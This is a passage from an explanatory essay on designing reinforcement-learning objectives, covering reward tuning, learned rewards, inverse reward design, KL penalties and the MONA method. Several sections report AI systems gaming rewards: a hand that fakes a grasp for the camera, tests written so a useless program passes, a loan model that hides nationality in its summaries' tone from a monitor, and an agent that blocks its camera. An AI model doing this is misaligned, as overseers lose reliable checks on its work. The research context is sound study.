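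The base model could solve nearly all the problems that the trained model could. It also gave a fairly high probability to the solutions that the trained model wrote, although the researchers checked this on only two problems. Six reinforcement learning algorithms gave similar results. Yue and colleagues conclude that current training of this kind makes a model more efficient at finding solutions it could already produce, but doesn't teach it fundamentally new ways to reason.

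*Distillation*, in which a small model imitates solutions written by a stronger one, had a different effect. A model distilled from R1 solved more problems than its base model at every number of attempts. The small model could therefore represent better reasoning than reinforcement learning on its own attempts had found. Guo and colleagues similarly report that a model with 32 billion weights scored 47.0% on AIME after long reinforcement learning and 72.6% after distillation from R1.

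The conclusion depends on what counts as new. Every possible solution has some probability under the base model, so enough attempts would eventually produce it. The random network that became AlphaGo Zero also gave every legal move some probability, but few people would say that its training only made existing strategies more frequent. If training raises the chance of a solution from one in a billion to one in two, then for a user's purposes the model has discovered it. Yue and colleagues anticipate this objection and reply that their base models succeeded within 128 or 1,024 attempts, which is a practical number to run. This is a good reply for the problems they tested, but it doesn't cover problems that neither the base model nor the trained one solved.

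Their training was also modest by the field's standards. One of the programming models they tested trained for 832 steps on 12,000 problems, compared with 10,400 steps for R1-Zero. When they had the model write 32 answers to each training question instead of 8, it improved slightly at large $k$, but the base model still overtook it. They leave open whether much more training would change the result.

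In 2025, NVIDIA researchers tested this with a method called ProRL, training a small model for more than 2,000 steps on a wide mixture of tasks, including logic puzzles. The trained model solved some puzzles that the starting model failed however many attempts it had. The gains were largest where the starting model had been weakest. On some mathematics tests, the trained model solved fewer problems at large $k$ than the starting model, which was already strong on them, as Yue and colleagues would predict. So both groups may be right about different tasks. However, ProRL's starting model had been distilled from R1, so it wasn't an ordinary base model.

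*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) also argues that a model can go beyond its base model when trained with a *curriculum*, a planned progression of tasks. This would address the problem of groups in which every answer is wrong. If a model solves a hard problem once in a million attempts, a group of 16 attempts will almost never include a success. Training first on an easier problem that needs part of the same method could earn rewards straight away and make the model more likely to solve the hard one.

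The narrowing that Yue and colleagues found matters to users mainly when they can check answers automatically, because they can then run the base model 256 times and keep the correct answer. Users without such a check will usually prefer the trained model, since one correct answer among 256 is little help if nobody can tell which it is.

### Human data and experience

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) argue that human data is running out as a source of progress, because most of the text that could improve a strong model has been used or soon will be, and no existing text contains the theorems and technologies that people haven't discovered yet. They expect future systems to learn mainly from the results of their own actions, over months or years instead of single conversations. The argument extends Sutton's bitter lesson to language models.

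Silver and Sutton see human judgement as a second limit. If an expert rates a system's proposals before anyone tries them, the system can't learn a strategy that the expert underrates. They therefore want *grounded* rewards, which measure the consequences of what the system does. Human feedback can be grounded too, for example when a person rates a cake after eating it instead of judging the recipe on paper. A system that helps people learn a language could use their exam results as a reward. A measured reward can still be a poor stand-in for what the user wants, so they suggest letting users' feedback adjust which measurements count.

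Silver and Sutton argue that a system that only imitates human reasoning would inherit today's mistakes. A system that had learned from human thought 5,000 years ago might have explained physical events by spirits, and one trained 300 years ago would have used Newton's mechanics. People moved beyond each way of thinking by making predictions and testing them against the world. Silver and Sutton also think human language is highly unlikely to be the best medium for thought. R1-Zero's mixing of languages is at most weak evidence for this, since both languages were human.

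The history of physics is stronger evidence for the need for experiments than for leaving out human text. The people who replaced Newton's mechanics had learned it first. Silver and Sutton object only to imitation on its own, and one of their main examples, DeepMind's AlphaProof, began with about 100,000 proofs by human mathematicians.

Sutton has been more sceptical of language models elsewhere. In a talk covered in NUS News' *Experience beats knowledge* (2025), he showed a video of a baby exploring its toys to illustrate how people gain new knowledge from experience. The article says language models still can't do this. That is a fair description of a model that only predicts text, but it fits R1-Zero less well, because R1-Zero improved by learning from the results of its own attempts. Still, it learned only about problems with known answers and stopped learning when training ended.

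Other researchers regard human text as a good place to start. Karpathy expects that practice on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming, could take models beyond the best human experts. In a 2025 reply to Sutton, he described pretraining as a crude substitute for evolution, which builds a great deal into an animal's brain before it has any experience of its own. Guo and colleagues similarly think that base models already have much of the potential for complex reasoning, and that hard questions, a reliable verifier and enough computation bring it out.

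### Results that were new to people

If human text set a strict limit on discovery, a system that starts from it could never find anything people didn't already know. A few results bear directly on this, and for each one it matters who checked it and which part of the system made the discovery.

After learning from human proofs, AlphaProof generated about 100 million more by working with a formal proof system. Silver and Sutton report that it was the first program to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and that it proves theorems quite differently from human mathematicians. The proof system checked every step, so the proofs' correctness doesn't depend on human judgment. But olympiad problems already have known solutions, so the result shows that a learner can move away from the human style of its first examples, and is weaker evidence that it can find mathematics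 nobody knows.

AlphaEvolve, which DeepMind announced in 2025, used language models to find a new way to multiply matrices. The models propose changes to a computer program, an automatic evaluator scores the results, and the best programs become the starting point for further proposals. One search produced a method that multiplies two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The standard comparison, a 1969 method applied twice, needs 49. Anyone can check the new method by writing out the algebra, and other mathematicians soon derived a version from it that doesn't need complex numbers.

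The language models in AlphaEvolve had learned from human text and didn't change during the search. AlphaEvolve made the discovery by trying many proposals and keeping those that scored well, much as in the evolved sorting programs, but its proposals were far better than random changes. This counts strongly against the idea that human text puts a strict ceiling on what a language model can discover, at least where an exact evaluator exists. It is also consistent with Yue and colleagues' findings, because a base model that is occasionally right can be very productive if something reliably picks out its successes.

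Claims of new theorems need more checking than a count of multiplications. Even if a proof checker accepts the proof, people have to check the formal statement, as they do for a verified program, and find out whether anyone has already proved the theorem. Experts also have to read any proof written only in ordinary mathematical language.

Even a confirmed discovery doesn't show what the same system would have found without human text. In Go, DeepMind could compare programs that had learned from human games with one that hadn't. The matching experiment for language models would start reinforcement learning from random weights, and the model would never earn a first reward. It would be more practical to pretrain several base models on different text, give them the same reinforcement learning, and see whether they end up with different solutions.

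## How do people arrive at an objective in practice, and how well does it work?

Mathematics problems come with answers that a computer can check, but most tasks don't, so somebody has to make up an objective for them. Designers usually do this by trial and error. They propose a reward, train a policy with it, watch how the policy behaves, and revise the reward until they like the result. This catches obvious faults, but the final reward may work only with the learner and the situations they tried.

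### Tuning by trial and error

*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi et al., 2021) reviews 19 publications on reinforcement learning for self-driving cars. Eight research groups told Knox and colleagues how they had designed their rewards, and all eight had used trial and error. Each group started with a weighted sum of several terms and adjusted the terms or their weights until the learner produced a satisfactory policy.

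At least 13 of the 19 publications used rewards based on driving heuristics, such as staying near the centre of the lane or not changing lanes. A penalty for changing lanes also discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably.

Knox and colleagues then checked the rewards without training anything. They compared staying parked with driving well until a crash halfway through the trip. Almost anyone would prefer staying parked, but seven of the nine rewards they could evaluate gave the drive with the crash a higher total. This happens easily, for example when a car earns 1 point per kilometre and loses 3 for a crash. Crashing halfway through a 10 km trip then earns 2 points, while staying parked earns none.

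The other two rewards passed this test, but a designer also needs to know how much risk a reward tolerates. In an example from Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, a successful trip earns 10 points, staying parked earns 0, and a crash costs 50. A car that crashes on one trip in ten then averages

$$0.9 \cdot 10 - 0.1 \cdot 50 = 4$$

points, so the learner does better by driving than by staying parked. Driving stops being worthwhile only when the car crashes on more than one trip in six.

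Knox and colleagues calculated this break-even point for all nine rewards. Even the most cautious reward would favour driving over staying parked for a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as their rough estimate for drunk 16- and 17-year-olds. (One of the nine came from a racing video game, where real-world safety standards don't apply.)

A designer might have a good reason to keep the crash penalty low. If it is high while the car still drives badly, the learner may find that never moving is best and stop improving. Knox and colleagues suggest starting from a better policy, or starting with a low penalty and raising it to its proper value as the car improves. The low penalty is then a temporary training aid, and the objective still reflects how bad a crash is.

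Trial and error can hide such faults because designers judge the behaviour they see, usually with measures other than the reward. A half-trained policy may drive acceptably even if the best policy under the same reward would not. Knox and colleagues suspect that designers often train for longer once they have settled on a reward, which gives the learner more time to find the policy that scores higher but drives unacceptably. They do not object to trial and error when designers use it to adjust a separate shaping bonus, or when watching the policy changes the designer's mind about what they want.

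### Rewards that suit only one learner

A reward can also work well with one learning algorithm and badly with another. Booth, Knox and colleagues studied this in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), using a small grid world with food in one corner and water in another. The agent should be hungry for as few of its 200 steps as possible. It stops being hungry only when it eats, it can't eat while thirsty, and it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty at each step. The designer chooses four reward values, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

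Booth and colleagues trained agents with 5,196 rewards, using the same algorithm but different discount factors. They ranked the rewards by how well the agents did at the real task. The rankings at discount factors of 0.99 and 0.8 were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.07, where 1 would mean the same order. One reward led to more than seven times as much success at 0.8 as at 0.99.

They then asked 30 people experienced in reinforcement learning, mostly PhD students, to design a reward and choose an algorithm and its settings. All the available algorithms could learn from the plain objective of 1 point for each step without hunger. But 97% of participants added rewards or penalties for other things, and 53% submitted a reward whose best policy failed at the task in at least one arrangement of the food and water. Most of these rewards worked when the food and water were in neighbouring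 corners and failed when they were in opposite ones.

The most common mistake was to score each situation by how good it seemed, without adding up the points the agent would collect over time. One participant gave 1 point for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for being hungry but not thirsty, −0.35 for being thirsty but not hungry, and −1 for being both. The best policy under these scores is to stay at the water and drink forever, even though the ranking sounds sensible.

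To see why, suppose the food is nine steps from the water. An agent that reaches the food without becoming thirsty earns about 2.7 points on the way and about 9 from eating until it is thirsty, then loses about 9 walking back hungry and thirsty. It gains under 3 points in nearly 30 steps, or about 0.1 per step. An agent that stays at the water earns 0.3 on most steps and loses 1 on at most a tenth of them, which averages at least 0.17 per step.

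Booth and colleagues also looked for *overfitting*, meaning that a participant had tuned a reward to one particular learner. They tested each participant's rewards with three standard algorithms, and counted the final choice as overfitted if an earlier attempt did much better with at least one of them. By this measure, 15 of the 22 participants they could assess (68%) had overfitted. The measure is generous, because any of several discarded rewards could beat the final one with any of the three algorithms. But some of the differences were huge, as when one participant discarded a reward that scored about 138,000 with one algorithm and submitted one that scored about 1,000.

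### Checking a reward against people's preferences

Knox and colleagues' comparison of a crash with a parked car can be made into a general check. A person says which of two behaviours is better, for many pairs, and the designer counts how often the reward ranks them the same way. If $P$ pairs agree and $Q$ disagree, and there are no ties, the *trajectory alignment coefficient* that Muslimani and colleagues proposed in 2025 is

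$$\frac{P - Q}{P + Q}.$$

The coefficient is 1 when the reward and the person order every pair the same way and −1 when they order every pair oppositely. In the driving example, the reward ranks a successful trip first, then the car that crashes one time in ten, then staying parked, then a certain crash. A person would probably rank staying parked above the car that crashes one time in ten. The four options form six pairs, and the two rankings differ only on that one, so the coefficient is $(5-1)/6 \approx 0.67$. The coefficient gives every disagreement the same weight, so it can be fairly high even when, as here, the disagreement is about whether an unsafe car should drive at all.

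The coefficient seems to help designers. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) asked 11 practitioners to choose eight reward weights for a game in which a spacecraft must land on a pad. Everyone could see the totals that their reward gave to pairs of recorded landings, and six also saw the coefficient. Policies trained with those six people's rewards landed on the pad 63% of the time on average, compared with 20% for the other five. With so few people, the size of this difference is very uncertain. Tuning was slow for both groups, which changed the weights 44 times on average with the coefficient and 50 times without it.

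### When a language model writes the reward

Language models can now do most of the work of designing a reward. A model reads a description of the task, often with the simulator's code, and writes several rewards as short programs. The system trains a policy with each reward, ranks the policies, and gives the model feedback for the next round. *Eureka*, the best-known system of this kind, wrote eight rewards for a simulated arm that has to press a button. The resulting policies had success rates ranging from 0% to 89%.

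*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), by researchers from Anthropic, its fellowship programme and the University of Edinburgh, introduces BIRD, a benchmark for comparing such systems. Claude Opus 5 wrote the rewards. For most systems, it wrote eight in each of five rounds, so each search trained 40 policies.

The researchers tested 30 design choices, some from earlier systems and some of their own, and only four clearly helped:

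- keeping the version of a policy that scored highest on its own reward during training
- giving the model a summary of the feedback
- ranking rewards by whether the policy completed the task
- showing the model the last four turns of its work

Many of the researchers' own ideas had no clear benefit, but two new systems they built by combining a few simple choices beat all six published systems in their comparison. Later rounds helped less and less, probably because the model mostly adjusted the weights in a sum, as people do.

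The search didn't bring the rewards closer to the *reference reward*, which people had written for each task and which was not given to the model. On one group of tasks, the best reward moved significantly closer to it in only 1 of 40 combinations of system and task, and further away in 10. The policies still improved, so very different rewards can produce successful behaviour. This fits Booth and colleagues' finding that a reward's usefulness depends on the learner.

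Two of the paper's authors watched recordings of the policies to check whether high scores meant good behaviour, rating whether each policy had done the task and how natural it looked. HumanoidBench, one of the sets of tasks, has a simulated human-like robot walk and crawl. Nine of its 67 policies earned more than 75% of the reference reward, and the authors judged all nine unnatural. Two policies that they wrote by hand, one that hopped backwards and one that rocked in place, earned a similar reward. The fault was therefore in the human-written reward, and a language model that searches well will find it more often.

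In another task, a robot had to scratch a simulated patient's itch. One policy scored well on the reference reward even though it pressed the patient's arm at one point with over 3 kilonewtons, roughly the weight of 300 kg and enough to cause severe pain.

The study had only two raters, who knew its purpose but not which system had produced each recording. They agreed less about naturalness than about whether the robot had done the task. These limitations matter little for the HumanoidBench result, because the raters gave the lowest possible naturalness score in 70 of 73 ratings there, and other people would be unlikely to call hopping backwards a normal walk.

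The force on the arm is a different problem because nobody can see it in a video. Raters' judgments of whether a robot had completed its task correlated strongly with the benchmark for simple jobs such as opening a drawer (0.78) but only weakly for care tasks (0.36). Some of the systems use a model's ratings of still frames instead of a benchmark score. These ratings were least accurate for the highest-scoring policies, with an error of about 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 1. As the policies improve, such a system has less reliable information for choosing between them.

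### Learning a reward from comparisons

A designer can also avoid writing the reward and have a neural network learn it from people's judgments. A person watches two short clips and picks the better one. The network gives each clip a total reward, and training adjusts these totals to predict the person's choices. The usual assumption is the *Bradley–Terry model*, which dates from 1952. If the network gives clips A and B totals of $R(A)$ and $R(B)$, the probability that the person picks A is

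$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{R(A)}}{e^{R(A)} + e^{R(B)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R(A) - R(B))}}.$$

Suppose A has a total of 2 and B has 1. The model predicts that the person picks A with probability $1/(1+e^{-1}) \approx 0.73$. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual choice, so it is 0.31 if the person picks A and 1.31 if they pick B. If people pick A nine times out of ten, training moves the difference between the totals towards $\ln 9 \approx 2.2$.

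The network can also predict choices nobody has made. If a third clip C has a total of 0, the model predicts that people would pick A over C about 88% of the time. A standard learner then trains a policy on the learned reward, usually while people keep comparing new clips.

Learning from human comparisons works because people can often recognise good behaviour that they couldn't specify. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind taught a simulated one-legged robot to do a backflip with about 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour. Writing a reward for a backflip would mean deciding how to score the height, rotation and landing, and how to weigh them against each other. A person comparing two clips only has to see which looks more like a backflip.

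However, the person can judge only what the clip shows. The simulated hand that Krakovna and colleagues describe appeared to grasp a ball but had learned to hover between the ball and the camera. If raters can't tell the real grasp from the fake one, they will pick each about half the time. The model will then give both the same total, so training won't favour the real grasp, which is harder. As with the reward for flipping a brick, a condition is missing, but here the raters left it out without knowing.

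The formula also makes assumptions about people. Suppose a rater would pick the better of two clips 99% of the time but presses the wrong button in one comparison out of ten. The choices then favour the better clip only

$$0.9 \cdot 0.99 + 0.1 \cdot 0.01 \approx 89\%$$

of the time. The network infers a difference in reward of about 2.1, when the correct difference is about 4.6. Muslimani and colleagues' 2026 paper proposes a different loss for such cases. They prove that, in an idealised limit, errors like these don't change which reward comes out best, provided that each comparison is more likely to be right than wrong.

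Mistaken assumptions about people can matter more when a network infers the reward from demonstrations, because the result depends on an assumed explanation of why a person acted as they did. If someone steers a robot arm clumsily, the network may infer that they wanted the arm to go where it ended up. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, proved that a tiny error in the assumed model of human behaviour can lead to a very large error in the inferred reward. Their proof uses a person who behaves oddly in exactly the situations recorded in the data, which is unlikely in practice.

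They also proved that the average squared error in the reward is at most proportional to the error in the model of the person, provided that making an outcome more valuable never causes people to turn back to an action they had started to avoid, and that a few similar conditions hold. Improving the model then lowers this limit. In their experiments, including those with demonstrations from real people, small errors in the model didn't cause large errors in the reward. But they also give a simple navigation task in which the first condition fails, so a designer can't assume it holds.

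### Treating the written reward as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) starts from a reward that a designer has already written. The robot treats this reward as evidence about what the designer wanted in the situations they had in mind, rather than following it literally.

In one example, a robot has to reach a target. Its designer expects it to meet dirt paths and grass, so she writes a reward for arriving quickly and staying off the grass. She doesn't mention lava because it never occurred to her. A robot that follows this reward has no reason to avoid lava and may drive straight across it.

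The robot can use Bayes' rule to reason about what she meant:

$$P(\text{intention} \mid \text{reward}) \propto P(\text{reward} \mid \text{intention}) \cdot P(\text{intention}).$$

The first factor on the right is the probability that a designer with this intention would have written this reward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that designers are more likely to write a reward if it leads to behaviour they like *in the training environment*. A designer who wanted the robot to drive on grass probably wouldn't have written a reward that keeps it off the grass, so the robot can rule that intention out. But a designer who hates lava and one who doesn't mind it would have been equally happy with this reward, because the training environment had no lava. The robot should therefore remain unsure whether its designer minds lava.

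The robot also has to act on this uncertainty in the right way. Suppose each step costs 1 point. The direct route takes 6 steps, two of them over lava, and a detour takes 12. The robot considers it equally likely that crossing a square of lava is worth −10, 0 or 10 points.

| Value of a lava square | Direct route | Detour |
|---|---|---|
| −10 | −26 | −12 |
| 0 | −6 | −12 |
| 10 | 14 | −12 |
| Average | −6 | −12 |
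| Worst case | −26 | −12 |

A robot that maximises average reward still drives over the lava, because the possibilities that lava is good and that it is bad cancel out. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore have the robot choose the route with the best worst case, which is the detour.

In experiments on small grids, the robot that inferred the designer's intention entered the lava much less often than the robot that took the reward literally. This was true even when it had no sensor for lava and received only a list of 50 numbers for each square. Both robots did worse when the designer had based the reward on a classifier that sorted every square into dirt, grass or target. The literal robot did worse because the classifier sometimes labelled lava as the target. The other did worse because it had to infer the intention from behaviour planned on squares that were already classified, and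 a classification isn't a simple weighted sum of the 50 numbers.

The same caution would have made the robot avoid the unfamiliar squares even if they had held gold. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest that the robot should ask the designer in such cases. The method requires information about which situations the designer had in mind, and a set of possible intentions that includes something close to the right one. They tested the method only with rewards that are simple weighted sums.

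Booth and colleagues' study supports the idea behind inverse reward design. Of their 30 participants, 83% wrote a reward that worked when the food and water were close together, but only 47% wrote one that worked when they were far apart. Many of these rewards were reliable evidence about the easy layouts but misleading about the hard ones. However, the method would have helped only if the participants had been thinking of the easy layouts, but the instructions asked for a reward that worked in every layout.

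### Written principles and scoring rubrics

Developers of language models can write what they want in ordinary language, because the models can read it. OpenAI's Model Spec, first published in 2024 and revised several times since, ranks the sources of a model's instructions. OpenAI's own rules come first, then instructions from the developer who builds a product with the model, then the user's. It also sets defaults that developers or users can change.

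The constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026 relies more on explanation. It gives reasons for most of its instructions, leaves a lot to the model's judgment, and includes a short list of things the model must never do, such as help someone build a weapon that could kill many people.

A learner needs a number, though, and these documents are prose. Take the Model Spec's instruction not to be sycophantic, meaning that the model shouldn't flatter users or agree with them just to please them. Developers could turn this into a training signal as follows:

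1. They collect or generate requests where the instruction matters, such as a user asking for an opinion on a weak business plan.
2. The model writes several answers to each request.
3. A second model reads the instruction along with the answers, and picks the better answer or gives each one a score.
4. The scores serve as the reward, or the choices train a reward model in the same way as human comparisons.

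Anthropic described a version of this that uses comparisons, called constitutional AI, in 2022. In deliberative alignment, which OpenAI published in 2024, the model also trains on examples in which it reasons about the relevant rules before answering. In both cases the developer writes a sentence, but the objective is another model's interpretation of it. If the judge classifies praise for the plan's one good idea as flattery, the model being trained will learn to avoid that praise too.

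A *rubric* leaves less to the judge by listing specific criteria, each with a number of points. For a question about chest pain, a rubric might give 5 points for advising emergency care and 3 for asking when the pain started, and take away 4 for stating a diagnosis without evidence. The score is the total divided by the 8 points available, so an answer that does all three scores $(5+3-4)/8 = 0.5$, while one that only advises emergency care scores $5/8 \approx 0.63$.

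In 2025 OpenAI released HealthBench, a medical test for which 262 doctors helped write more than 48,000 criteria covering 5,000 conversations. Using such a list as a reward has the same weakness as using a test suite, because an answer can meet every criterion and still contain dangerous advice that nobody thought to list.

Researchers have begun to test the documents themselves. In October 2025, Zhang and colleagues, including researchers from Anthropic, generated scenarios that force a choice between two reasonable principles and gave them to 12 leading models. The models' answers differed significantly in more than 70,000 scenarios. These disagreements often pointed to a problem in the written principles. For example, a principle telling a model to assume that users mean well can conflict with one telling it to withhold dangerous information, and the text may not specify which comes first.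 OpenAI's models also broke the Model Spec far more often in scenarios with such disagreement. Models acting as judges sometimes disagreed about whether an answer complied, so better training alone wouldn't fix the problem without someone deciding what the text means.

A model can also fail to follow a clear principle. In *SpecEval*, also from 2025, Ahmed and colleagues checked 16 models from six companies against more than 100 statements from the companies' published guidelines, and found gaps in compliance of up to 20%. They used the companies' own models as judges, so a company can't easily say that an outsider misread its rules. But a model may miss the same problems its maker misses, so the true gaps could be larger. Compliance also depends on the wording. In Roth and colleagues' 2026 experiment, naming the forbidden files worked much better than a vague warning.

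### What each method asks of the designer

| Method | What the designer must state | What is left to inference | How errors show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuning a reward by hand | Every term and its weight | Nothing, since the learner takes the reward literally | Odd behaviour in the situations tried, and often nothing until the learner or the situation changes |
| Having a language model write the reward | A description of the task and a way to rank the policies | The terms and weights | High scores with behaviour that looks wrong or does unseen harm |
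| Learning from comparisons | Which of two clips is better | The whole reward | Behaviour that only looks right to the raters |
| Inverse reward design | A reward and the situations it was meant for | What the designer would want elsewhere | Too much caution, or a wrong guess if no candidate intention is close |
| Principles and rubrics | Sentences or criteria | What they mean in each case, unless a criterion settles it | Models or judges that disagree, and answers that meet the wording only |

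The robot that scratched a patient's arm illustrates these differences. Someone tuning a reward by hand would have to think of adding a penalty for force and choose its size. A language model might propose the penalty unprompted, but the search would keep it only if the ranking took force into account. Raters comparing clips wouldn't notice the force unless the video displayed it. Inverse reward design would make the robot cautious about pressing hard if the designer had only considered gentle contact, but the robot might then not press hard enough to scratch. A principle such as "don't hurt the patient" covers excessive force even if nobody anticipated it, but a judge can apply it only with the force sensor's reading.

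## When is it worth restricting what a learner may find?

An unrestricted search can find unexpected solutions that are good, such as Move 37, or bad, such as the flipped brick. If the designer limits the search to familiar solutions, it will find neither kind. To exclude only the bad ones, the designer has to build in some information about what they want, for example that the brick must stay the right way up. Developers often train language models with a penalty that lacks such information.

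### A penalty for leaving the reference model

The *reference model* is the language model from which reinforcement learning starts. Developers often subtract a penalty from the reward that grows as the trained model's probabilities move away from those of the reference model. For a given question, let $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ be the reference model's probability of giving answer $y$, $\pi(y)$ the trained model's probability, and $r(y)$ the reward. The learner then maximises

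$$\sum_y \pi(y)\, r(y) \;-\; \beta \sum_y \pi(y) \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}.$$

The second sum is the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. It is zero when the two are the same and positive otherwise. The number $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty.

The best policy under this objective has a simple form:

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta},$$

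where $Z$ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives the proof line by line. Solving the formula for $r(y)$ and putting the result into the objective turns it into

$$\beta \log Z \;-\; \beta \sum_y \pi(y) \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi^*(y)}.$$

The first term doesn't depend on $\pi$, and the second is a KL divergence from $\pi^*$, so the objective is highest when $\pi = \pi^*$. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) notes that this holds whether the reward comes from human preferences or a verifier.

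Developers have a good reason to use the KL penalty. Without it, the best policy is to give only the highest-scoring answer every time, as Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) point out in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*. In practice, models trained without the penalty write less fluent and more repetitive text. Korbak and colleagues interpret training with the penalty as Bayesian updating, with the reference model as the starting belief and the reward as evidence. On this view the penalty is a heuristic, because it favours answers that were already likely under the reference model, which was trained mostly on human writing.

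Suppose one answer has a reference probability of one in a million and a reward of 1, while every other answer has a reward of 0.

| $\beta$ | Factor $e^{1/\beta}$ | Probability of the rare answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 148 | 0.015% |
| 0.1 | 22,000 | 2.2% |
| 0.072 | 1.1 million | 52% |
| 0.05 | 485 million | 99.8% |

Halving $\beta$ from 0.1 to 0.05 takes the answer from rare to almost certain. These figures are the same whether the answer is a brilliant proof or a trick that fools the verifier, because the formula contains only the reward and the reference probability. Any $\beta$ high enough to suppress the trick also suppresses the proof. An answer with a reference probability of zero stays at zero, however high its reward. (These figures are for the best policy, which a learner may never reach.)

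The penalty does help when the reference model gives honest answers more often than tricks. If an honest answer has a reference probability of one in a thousand, the trick has one in a million, and both earn a reward of 1, the honest answer stays 1,000 times as likely at every $\beta$. If the trick earns 1.5 instead, the honest answer is still about seven times as likely at $\beta = 0.1$, but at $\beta = 0.05$ the trick is 22 times as likely. A developer who can't recognise the trick can't tell which setting is safe.

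Korbak and colleagues also describe a restriction that does contain information about the developer's intention. To stop a model from cursing, the developer can set the probability of every text with a curse word to zero and keep the relative probabilities of all other texts unchanged. This works because a program can recognise curse words from a list, but nobody has a similar list of all the ways to fool a verifier.

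### Approving a step without seeing its result

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose using human judgment to restrict what a learner finds. Their target is *multi-step* gaming, which needs at least two steps that achieve nothing on their own. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a step gets credit for the rewards that follow it, so a learner can pick up a step whose only purpose is to set up a later trick. MONA (short for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval) trains each step only on

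$$r_{\text{MONA}} = r^I + r^A,$$

where $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is an overseer's estimate of how useful the step will be later. The overseer can be a person or a model, but must not base the estimate on what the step actually led to. This is close to Cheng and colleagues' method at $\lambda = 0$, with approval in place of the designer's guess. It deliberately accepts the bias that they tried to keep small.

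Farquhar and colleagues built three small tests in which gaming takes more than one step.

| Task | Multi-step gaming | Ordinary reinforcement learning | MONA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write tests for a program, then write the program | Write easy tests that a useless program can pass | High training reward, poor results on separate tests | Lower training reward, better results on separate tests |
| Summarise a loan application, then decide from the summary | Hide the applicant's nationality in the summary | Used nationality | Did not use nationality |
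| Push one box into a hole while a camera watches | Block the camera with a box, then push in both boxes | Blocked the camera | Pushed in one box |

One of the programming problems was to sort a list. The model trained in the ordinary way wrote the same test ten times, using an already sorted list, and then wrote a program that returned its input unchanged. The MONA model called the built-in sorting function.

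In the loan task, the researchers made up the data so that the "correct" decision matched the applicant's nationality every time and their cash flow 70% of the time. With 1 point for a match and −1 for a mismatch, the best average without nationality is

$$0.7 \cdot 1 + 0.3 \cdot (-1) = 0.4.$$

The ordinary model scored higher than this, although a monitor found almost no mention of nationality in its summaries. It had learned to describe the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. When the researchers swapped only the nationalities, its score fell sharply, while the MONA model's score hardly changed. In one run they accidentally rewarded the ordinary model for mentioning nationality, and it still hid the information, so the monitor probably did not cause the hiding. The researchers suspect that the model already tended to avoid the subject before this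 training.

In these tests, MONA earned less training reward than ordinary reinforcement learning, but the extra reward from ordinary learning came from gaming. None of the tests contained a good solution that the overseer would have failed to foresee, so they don't measure the drawback that matters most here, which is missing such solutions. Farquhar and colleagues expect this drawback and say that Move 37 would be difficult or impossible to find with MONA. They prove that if the approval equals the return an expert would get from the next state onwards, a perfectly trained MONA policy does at least as well as the expert. MONA can therefore do better than imitation, though it will usually earn less reward than unrestricted learning.

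The quality of the approval matters too. When the researchers added a lot of noise to it in the camera task, the learner had to look several steps ahead to do the task well, but when it looked too far ahead, it blocked the camera again. In the loan task, they based the approval on the decision that a separate, fixed model made from the summary. The learner again conveyed nationality through the summary's tone, because this influenced the fixed model. Approval has to depend on whether a step looks sensible, which is nearly the opposite of the grounded rewards that Silver and Sutton recommend.

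MONA doesn't prevent gaming that takes a single step, such as a program that recognises the test inputs and returns stored answers. Farquhar and colleagues also cite Richard Ngo's objection that a system trained on short-term rewards might still learn to optimise for something further ahead. Another objection is that developers who notice gaming can correct the reward, while those who don't have little reason to accept MONA's lower scores. Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025. They think it could be worth using when even rare hidden failures are unacceptable and developers don't trust their monitoring to catch them all.

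The only follow-up study so far leaves this drawback unclear. In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) analysed DeepMind's released data for the camera task. Ordinary reinforcement learning gamed the task in 91.5% of attempts and did it as intended in 7.7%, while MONA gamed it in 0% and did it as intended in 99.9%. MONA's result used perfect approval, calculated from a policy that already did the task correctly. Heath replaced this with approval from a simple classifier trained on examples. The best version never gamed the task, but did it as intended in only 11.9% of attempts. Heath trained for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original study, and mostly ran each setting once. A learner that rarely accomplishes anything has little opportunity to cheat, so this result is weak evidence about whether learned approval is safe.

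### When people are part of the task

In the board game Diplomacy, seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe. They write down their orders and reveal them at the same time. A unit can support another player's move, and winning is almost impossible without cooperation. In the "no-press" version, players can't talk, so they can communicate only through their moves.

Cooperation requires shared conventions, and many different conventions can work equally well. A program that learned to drive among copies of itself might avoid collisions by always keeping left, but it would crash in a country where people keep right. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) gives language as the clearest example. Programs that learned to communicate by talking only to each other would almost certainly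 not end up speaking English, however much computation they had.

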